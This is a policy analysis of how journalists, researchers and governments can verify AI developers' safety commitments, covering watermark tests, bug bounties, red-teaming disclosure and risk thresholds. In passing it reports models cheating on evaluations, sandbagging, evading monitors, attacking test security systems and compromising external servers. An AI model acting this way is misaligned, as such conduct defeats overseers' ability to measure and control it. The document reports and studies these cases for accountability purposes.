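By 2026 the large developers were publishing long reports with their main models, and the argument had shifted to what was missing from them. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a Californian law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Forlini (2026) describes the evidence in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would assess each new model in four categories of risk, including loss of control (an AI system escaping human direction), and assign it a tier from one to three in each. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers.

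Anyone could repeat this check by comparing four public documents. It shows that OpenAI didn't publish the tiers in its system cards. Staff may still have assigned them internally, although the company's reply didn't mention any unpublished ratings. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law. It described an older document, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements.

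The accusation is weaker under the Seoul pledge. METR lists the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's Seoul framework, and OpenAI published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under it. OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no category for loss of control. A company with two frameworks can thus satisfy one without fully satisfying the other, so a critic has to establish which one the pledge refers to.

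Google introduced its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Commitment 6 requires reports only for "public" releases, so it did not require one for that launch, however capable the model was. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's safety approach on 13 October.

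Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on independent external safety testing and another on work with other third parties. In April 2025, journalists had to ask Google whether outsiders had taken part in testing. They can now check the published account with the testers.

### How to test a watermark

Commitment 5 lets companies mark AI-generated audio and images with provenance data, which is a record attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a signal in the pixels or sound that is usually too faint for people to notice. Either mark should identify the service or model that made the file. Companies also promised to develop tools that can determine whether their own system made a particular file.

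A researcher can test most of this as an ordinary customer:

1. Check that the product is in scope. The commitment excludes content that people can readily distinguish from reality, such as an obvious cartoon, and the default voices of AI assistants.
2. Generate a few hundred realistic images or clips, using the website, the app and the developer interface, since a company may mark files in one and not in another. Save the original files, because a screenshot loses the provenance data.
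3. Open each file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it, and look for a provenance record that identifies the service or model.
4. Run the company's detector on the generated files and on ordinary photographs. The generated files show how often the detector misses a mark, and the photographs show how often it raises a false alarm.
5. Crop, compress and re-save copies of the generated files, then run the detector again.

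The sample size limits what the researcher can conclude. Suppose the detector recognises all 300 images in a test. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tries would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is below 5% when *p* exceeds about 1%. The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that the detector misses no more than about one image in a hundred, but only for the version tested and for similar prompts. With 30 images, the researcher could be equally confident only that the failure rate was below roughly 10%.

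A failed test is harder to interpret, because a file with no provenance record may carry a watermark instead, as the commitment allows. Only a detector can reveal an imperceptible watermark, and the company may keep its detector private, because it promised only to "develop" such tools. Without the detector, an outsider can't distinguish a hidden watermark from none. The access score is therefore 3 for a company that publishes its detector and 2 for one that doesn't. The promise to develop a detection tool also scores only 2, because a public tool proves that the company kept the promise, but a company with no public tool may have a private one.

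Even a clear failure may not be a breach. The commitment doesn't define "robust", and it requires companies to mark content only from systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed". Read literally, this wording exempts a company that never finishes its watermark. A critic could then cite only the promise to develop one, which has no deadline.

Unlike the document review by Wang and colleagues, a test of this kind can expose a product that doesn't do what its documentation describes.

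### How to read a bounty's terms

A bounty takes less work to check. The programme's rules should show which products and flaws it covers, who may take part, and whether participants may publish what they find. Companies can change these rules at any time, so a dated copy is worth keeping.

The exclusions in a bounty programme are often more informative than the rewards. A year after the White House announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. The programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta left out important safety concerns, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety practices, told Transformer that the commitment was worded so vaguely that even a bounty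 with many such exclusions "arguably complies".

Stein-Perlman's reading fits the text for Google, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI's programme, as Transformer described it, is harder to reconcile with the wording, because a bounty that covers nothing the model does barely includes the AI product. Transformer treated this as a failure to meet the commitment. That seems the better view, but the standard for bounties, though generally clear, leaves room for another reading here.

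A researcher who submits a real flaw should record how long the company takes to reply, whether it pays, and whether it fixes the problem. One ignored report isn't strong evidence about a whole programme, but a pattern across several researchers' reports would be.

### Legal risks for testers

Reading a bounty's rules or generating a few hundred images of landscapes carries almost no legal risk. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour is riskier, because the tester has to ask for things that the company's terms of use usually forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon. The company can suspend the tester's account, and its automated filters may do so before anyone reads the tester's explanation. Researchers whose projects depend on that model may be deterred more by the risk of losing access than by the risk of a lawsuit.

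Tests that go beyond prompts bring further risks. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. This fairly clearly covers breaking into a server, but it is much less clear whether it covers persuading a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. That uncertainty may deter testers who don't have a lawyer. Even the watermark test could breach the company's terms at its last step, if they prohibit attempts to remove or weaken the marks.

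The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Neither pledge contains one. In commitment 4, companies promise to reward people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, but they don't promise to keep those people's accounts open. Many conventional software bug bounties include a safe harbour, but only for work within the programme's rules. If an AI company follows that model and excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, a researcher who finds one may get neither payment nor legal protection.

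## Can outsiders tell whether red-teaming and risk assessment were done, and done well?

In White House commitment 1, companies promise to red-team their major new models, using both staff and independent experts. In Seoul paragraph I, they promise to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it. Most outsiders learn about this work only from the model card, which the company writes. They can often tell that some testing took place, but rarely how well it was done.

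| Provision | Journalists | Researchers | Governments | Sufficiency standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team models inside the company (White House 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Partial |
| Red-team models with outside experts (White House 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | Partial |
| Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (Seoul I) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Partial before deployment, none for training |

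Commitment 1 lists dangers that deserve attention, such as biological weapons and hacking, but it sets no minimum number of tests, testers or days. The government scores are for Britain and the United States, whose institutes test models before release; most other governments know little more than journalists do.

### From the laboratory to the model card

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how much information from a test can fail to reach the public. The non-profit Future of Life Institute asked AI companies how they had tested their most capable public models, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes Google's answers about this one.

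Google said it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" (adjustments through further training) to the model between testing and release. The model card summary didn't mention them. Google still chose the survey option for companies that describe all such changes in their documentation, explaining that its full reports on new flagship models give more detail. Further training can alter what a model refuses to do. These changes may well have been trivial, but readers of the summary couldn't know there had been any. The published survey prints the same answer in OpenAI's column, apparently by mistake, so OpenAI's own answer is missing.

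In its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Google said an outside tester had more than three weeks of continuous access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers gave Google interim findings before the launch and more findings afterwards, so Google released the model without their complete results. The survey covers only the longest access any tester received, so a company that gave one tester a month and the others two days could truthfully answer "a month".

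Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It said the tests covered weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but did not say which firm tested for which danger.

Google publishes its own summary of the testers' findings and has the final say over what goes into the model card. It could therefore leave out a tester's doubts about the method without publishing anything false.

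The survey's questions on external testing don't cover whether a finding changed the release. A company that found and fixed a serious flaw could publish the same clean result as one that found nothing, although the first company's tests may have been much better.

Companies sometimes reveal such effects voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that staff using a new model internally had seen failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company temporarily suspended access and developed new tests. The disclosure is to OpenAI's credit, but it shows that a model can pass every test on a card because the tests measure the wrong things. Only people inside the company could have discovered that at the time.

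### What staff told journalists about rushed testing

Journalists have learned most about internal testing from the people who do it. In July 2024 the Washington Post described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and the company invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Testers compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

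A representative of the OpenAI team responsible for the tests confirmed that they took a week, which the representative said was long enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed for several weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities. If the results were alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version that it had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners", had tested extensively inside and outside the company to comply with the White House commitments, and would allow more time in future.

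Both sides therefore agree that the testing took a single week, but disagree about whether that was enough. Commitment 1 doesn't settle the disagreement. The story is also some of the best public evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to test at all, because OpenAI's critics confirm that the tests took place.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says GPT-4 had received six months of testing and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

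The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays two more specific complaints, one of which was that OpenAI had tested checkpoints, or intermediate versions of a model, instead of the final product. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. A few months later it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had evaluated an earlier checkpoint of its latest flagship model and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. This addresses much of the complaint, but the confirmation apparently didn't cover tests that need human experts.

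The other complaint was that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, weaker models to test how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them. Outsiders could partly check this complaint, because OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included such a result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that no standard requires these tests and that it documents its methods openly. CyberScoop quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as writing that people could reasonably disagree about whether the tests were necessary. He objected that OpenAI should have been clearer about backing away from an earlier commitment to do them.

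METR, an outside tester, went on the record to support the claim about testing time. It wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. This confirms that METR had little time, but it doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had. The comparison with GPT-4 is also imperfect, because automation may let a team do in days what once took weeks.

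The staff accounts are independent evidence about these OpenAI releases and would justify a score of 2 for them. The general score for journalists stays at 1 because two sets of leaks from one company don't provide regular evidence about twenty-six companies.

Journalists can also ask companies what they tested. In 2024 Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger listed in commitment 1. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company didn't specifically test for this, but said it did assess autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor. Such an admission is more credible than a claim to have done the tests, because the company gains nothing by it. It still doesn't prove a breach, because Meta could have argued that its models weren't powerful enough for the July 2023 text to cover them.

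### What outside testers may publish

Researchers can test a finished model, and if they break its safeguards within an hour, they have some reason to doubt the company's red-teaming. This evidence is weak, though, because even a good red team misses things. Researchers the company invites in before release can learn more, but they usually sign contracts that limit what they can tell others.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from these contracts. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. One excerpt requires them to submit research publications to OpenAI for written approval. It also makes a model's outputs confidential, including work that testers produced with it, if the model is unreleased on the date the tester wants to publish.

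Under this definition, if a test reveals something so alarming that OpenAI never releases the model, the results stay confidential. The definition also covers "versions and snapshots", so results from an early checkpoint could remain confidential even after the final model is on sale. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but that is a long time in this industry.

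METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is an example of such an arrangement working fairly well. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without some of its safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, so METR didn't consider any figure a robust measurement.

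OpenAI approved the publication of these unflattering details. METR (2026) said that OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, and that it understood the review to be a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". Readers can judge the reports OpenAI approved, but they don't know whether it blocked others.

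Outsiders may not know that a test took place. METR (2026) says in its confidentiality policy that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and that they refer to it by a codename. So METR's silence is not evidence that a company skipped outside testing. This is the main reason external red-teaming scores 2 and not 3.

METR obtained better terms for a broader study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that none of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. But they could redact their non-public information, and they could withdraw silently before approving its use. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good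 relations with the companies had influenced such decisions.

Outsiders can best judge a risk assessment when they see the company's reasoning as well as its model. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but criticised some of the reasoning and suspected that the model had behaved better because it recognised the tests. For a later review, on the risks of automating AI research, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version.

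Only a few companies give this kind of access, and only to a few researchers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve evaluations carried out in partnership with developers between March 2023 and September 2026, all of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers' score for internal testing therefore stays at 1.

### What companies told the survey

The 2026 survey covers more companies, but it relies on the companies' own answers. Five of the nine companies responded. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral and xAI have signed the Seoul pledge. In the table, a "helpful-only" model is one that answers any request, even a harmful one.

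| Company | Outside testers named | Deepest access for testers | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The US and British institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Helpful-only model | Varies by tester; OpenAI has the final say over its system card |
| Google | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | Google's own summary |
| Anthropic | The British institute | Not stated | By testers after Anthropic's review; also Anthropic's own summary |
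| Meta | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular and four organisations working on biosecurity | Helpful-only model | Not stated |
| Z.ai | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Z.ai signed the Seoul pledge, which affirms external red-teaming as a best practice, under the name Zhipu.ai. In its answer, Z.ai comes close to admitting that it broke the pledge, unless its model is not a frontier model.

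OpenAI's answers also raise a question about testers' independence. The company listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked capacity, so by OpenAI's account the two institutes were the only testers of that model without such ties. OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on results and doesn't regard free use of its models for testing as a financial incentive. That is a fair distinction, but readers of a card can't apply it unless they know who paid whom.

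OpenAI also said the outside tests ended after the model was in broad use inside the company. Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments requires an assessment before deployment, but doesn't specify whether internal use counts as deployment. If it does, tests that finish just before the public launch are too late.

### Governments that can see but don't speak

The British institute was the first government body to get developers to promise access to their models before release. In April 2024, journalists at Politico, not the institute, reported that three of four developers hadn't yet provided it. A month later, Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough given these problems. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

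Access then improved. In December 2024 the two institutes published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cautioned that an updated version might produce different findings and that their results weren't a judgment on whether the model was safe to release. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI was also showing UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and the design of its monitoring system. In May 2026 US AISI's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

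This access justifies a 2 rather than a 3 for internal testing. Officials can test a model before release and compare their results with the company's, but they can't see every test the company ran or skipped.

The American government published less as its access to AI models grew. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. That month Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order. Semafor reported that the decision in August to keep the framework private worried the industry, because companies that officials hadn't briefed might know too little to take part.

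The public knows about the framework mostly from leaks and a lawsuit. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers can examine those more thoroughly than closed ones, but only after the company can no longer recall them.

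The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and obtained 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that in November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an earlier agreement with the group.

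A government's access raises the score for governments alone, unless officials have a record of reporting what they find. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a company skipped the tests it promised, and they know that officials would have noticed. If officials would publicise a breach half the time, their silence lowers the chance of a breach to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If officials never publicise breaches, the chance stays at 20%.

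The threat of discovery may still improve safety by making companies behave better, even if nobody else can confirm it. Governments also sometimes act in ways that outsiders notice. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of approved partners, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Outsiders could infer that officials had security concerns, but not whether OpenAI's own tests were good or bad.

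In the summer of 2026, the British institute publicly reported that an Anthropic model had used social engineering (manipulating people) during one of its tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This shows that a government tester can disclose what it finds, which makes the institute's silence about other models slightly more informative, but only when outsiders know it tested them.

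### What companies could publish safely

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A full record of a biological weapons test could contain the dangerous instructions the test was meant to elicit, and a successful jailbreak is useful to criminals until the company blocks it. If test questions are published, developers may also train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without changing how dangerous the models are. Even METR, which has more reason than most to object to redactions, considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property.

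None of these reasons covers the basic facts about how a company tested a model. After release, it could publish the following at little risk:

- the version tested, and any changes made afterwards;
- the dates on which each round of testing began and ended;
- the names of the outside testers, their level of access, and any payment;
- the number of planned tests that the company didn't run or whose results it left out;
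- whether a finding delayed or changed the release;
- whether the company refused a tester permission to publish, and what kind of material it redacted.

Some of these have precedents. When outside experts reviewed the tests of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR's Lucas Sato later listed the kinds of material redacted from its GPT-5 report, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, without revealing their content.

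Most of these facts would still come from the company, but testers could confirm or dispute the ones that involve them if their contracts allowed it. Near misses are the hardest to publish safely. If a company reveals that it delayed a release because the model almost failed a test for biological weapons, it also tells criminals which model to attack. The company could instead say that a safety finding delayed the release, without naming the danger.

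## Can outsiders tell whether a risk threshold was crossed?

Seoul paragraphs II to IV ask a company to do four things in order: write down a threshold for how much risk is too much, measure its models against that threshold, decide whether a model has crossed it, and act on the decision. Outsiders can read what the company wrote, but they depend mostly on the company's own account for the other three steps.

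| Act | Journalists | Researchers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the thresholds, and the plan for a model that reaches them (II, III, IV) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Measure a model against the thresholds (II) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Decide whether the model has crossed one (II) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Act on the decision, if necessary by not developing or deploying the model (IV) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The government scores again apply to Britain and the United States. Officials there learn little from their institutes' tests about a model that a company has shelved or uses only internally, so the last act scores lower. All four acts score partial on the sufficiency standard because the text requires thresholds but lets each company define them.

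Anyone can find gaps in the companies' written frameworks. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments calls for a process that covers both further development and deployment. When METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had both, and Cohere's had neither.

### Could a stranger apply the thresholds?

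According to the Seoul footnote, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. One way to test this is to ask whether an outsider could make that assessment from everything a company has published.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most elaborate. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. In the policy's worked example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled in speed if a single year brings an 81-fold gain.

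An outsider could easily follow the arithmetic, but would need Anthropic's internal records of research costs and algorithmic improvements, and would then have to judge how much of any speed-up came from automation.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. An outsider would have to estimate how much damage hackers would do with and without the model, then decide how much extra help is "sufficient". The framework attaches no number to the threshold, so even full access to Google's data might not show whether a model had crossed it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

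OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", is more concrete. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find and develop "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

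OpenAI has published evidence for its one positive finding, on GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model broke out of the protected part of a browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results might well convince an outsider, but the post describes two hardened targets in detail, and the threshold requires "many". The post also calls the assessments "expert-led" without explaining how much the experts helped. Researchers can't easily repeat the main benchmark tests, because OpenAI ran them with special access for cybersecurity work, not with the settings ordinary customers get.

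### Scores without a rule for combining them

OpenAI gives outsiders the most information about biological risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat, which is roughly what OpenAI calls "High" capability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", usually based on how well experts score. Because Astra refuses to answer some questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

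| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra scores above the threshold on two tests, or three if refusals count as successes. OpenAI cautiously used the higher scores and treated the model as High. But it gave no rule for how many thresholds a model must exceed to be rated High, and it is considering retiring two of the four tests because they may have become too easy for models. Outsiders can check each score against its threshold, but they can't tell what the next model would have to score to get a different rating.

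For the "Critical" level in biology, OpenAI used four other tests, three of them new, and Astra crossed none of the thresholds. OpenAI set the new thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired two older tests. In one of them, some versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test's software to work out how many answers were correct. That is a good reason to drop a test, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. But OpenAI still chooses the tests and thresholds, and decides when to change either.

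### What "critical" meant for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached that conclusion only the night before. It tightened security, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra had definitely reached the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

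This sequence does not by itself show a broken promise, because crossing the highest threshold does not forbid a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, lets the company release a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it requires those safeguards even during development. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards met this test.

OpenAI's evidence included test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a test in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but it isn't obvious whether 91.5% is enough for a model with these abilities, and the public wording contains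 no figure to compare it with.

OpenAI also published results that weakened its own case. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when OpenAI's testers push it to. If a model ever did this unprompted, OpenAI's measurements would understate the model's abilities, and the company might wrongly conclude that the model was below a threshold. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

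Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI announced the rating before the release and that the system card contained the promised test results. They couldn't confirm OpenAI's claims that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paused some training for two weeks, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Verifying a delay would require the original schedule, which OpenAI's posts don't give. The Critical rating is still more believable than a rating just below it would have been, because it brought restrictions and extra expense. But OpenAI also had something to gain from the rating, since it advertises how powerful the model is.

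### Precaution without a firm finding

The August announcement and Astra's High rating in biology were both precautions rather than findings. OpenAI said that laboratory studies with human participants might eventually change the biology rating. Anthropic (2026) describes taking the same approach when its models were clearly near a threshold but its staff couldn't tell whether the models had passed it.

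This is sensible for safety, and it lets outsiders ask whether the safeguards are in place without first knowing whether the model crossed the threshold. But the company never has to say where the threshold lies, so outsiders can't use its decision about one model to judge its decision about the next.

A decision that a model is below a threshold needs more scrutiny, because it lets the company avoid extra safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, and METR reviewed the report. The report at least gave outsiders reasoning to examine, which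 a bare statement that the model was below the threshold would not have done.

### The Midas Project's complaints

Two complaints by the Midas Project in 2026 show how far outsiders can hold a company to its own safety framework. In the first, the watchdog argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework requires those safeguards only when a high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report.

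So a company can publish a rule and wait to decide what it means until the rule starts to matter. OpenAI may have intended its reading all along, but outsiders couldn't know that before the release, and readers of the framework can easily miss a clarification in a model's safety report.

The second complaint, in September, was about the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's latest system cards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini and a colleague that companies are free to choose their rules but must then follow them. OpenAI's rules are in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It names harmful manipulation as a fourth category but defines no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to watch for misuse after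 release.

Outsiders can infer some of Astra's missing tiers. The top cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, so Astra belongs in Tier 3 for cyber. The second tier for biological weapons closely matches the High threshold, which suggests Tier 2 for that domain.

The missing tier matters most for loss of control. To reach Tier 2, a model must be broadly equivalent to a human expert on long, complex tasks and able to "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". The system card reports that Astra, when told to, could hide deliberate underperformance and could "sometimes" evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI's staff could judge from the full results whether that counts as "reliably", but outsiders can't.

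The framework's wording gives OpenAI some discretion. It says OpenAI will use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or elsewhere, but it doesn't clearly promise to publish each tier. However, it also says that OpenAI reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Either staff did this for Astra, and OpenAI could have published the result in a line or two, or they didn't, and OpenAI departed from its own procedure. The Midas Project can't tell which happened, but its complaint is a reasonable basis for asking.

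### Why the promise not to deploy is the hardest to test

The strongest promise in the Seoul text is not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds. This promise has four possible outcomes.

| | The company releases the model | The company holds the model back |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk above the threshold** | Broken promise | Kept promise |
| **Risk below the threshold** | Ordinary launch | Business decision |

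Outsiders can see which column a model is in, provided they know that it exists. They usually can't see which row.

The text archived by AGORA lets companies proceed "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", so the commitment depends on the company's own assessment. A company that makes an honest mistake in that assessment has still followed the process. To prove a breach of that clause, an outsider would need evidence that the company itself thought the risk was too high, and a company that releases a model has little reason to provide that evidence.

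Holding a model back is just as ambiguous. A company may cancel a model because it is dangerous, because it costs too much to run, or because a rival has just released something better. In all three cases, outsiders hear nothing from the company, so they can't tell which reason applied. A company could even describe a commercial delay as caution, and few outsiders could contradict it.

A company can also use a model internally for months without releasing it, and the companies' frameworks differ in how they handle this. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. This promise is unusually specific, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination. For misuse risks such as hacking, Google DeepMind requires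 safeguards on a model's behaviour only for external releases, although it also has rules for protecting the model's weights. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its Critical threshold.

Accidents sometimes reveal a company's internal activity to outsiders. During one of OpenAI's hacking tests, its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, but it paused some of Astra's training afterwards. An incident like this gives someone outside the company evidence of what happened, but outsiders get no such evidence about a dangerous model that causes no accident.

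### How companies changed their frameworks in 2025 and 2026

Companies can also change the threshold. The table lists the main changes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have documented.

| Date | Company | Change | Public reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stops requiring one security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | The dangers in question come mostly from users or from the AI itself, not from stolen weights |
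| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Sharpens the definitions of its critical levels | To single out the threats that need the strictest governance |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its general promise to hold models back until safeguards are adequate | Pausing alone could leave less careful companies in the lead |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds lower thresholds and recommends stronger security against misuse | To address significant risks before they become severe |
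| July 2026 | Anthropic | Specifies that AI progress must actually speed up to meet the "acceleration" test for automated research | The threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

Anthropic's February change is the most important one for paragraph IV. The previous version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), called itself a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The current policy promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Elsewhere, the policy says Anthropic would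 "strongly consider" a pause.

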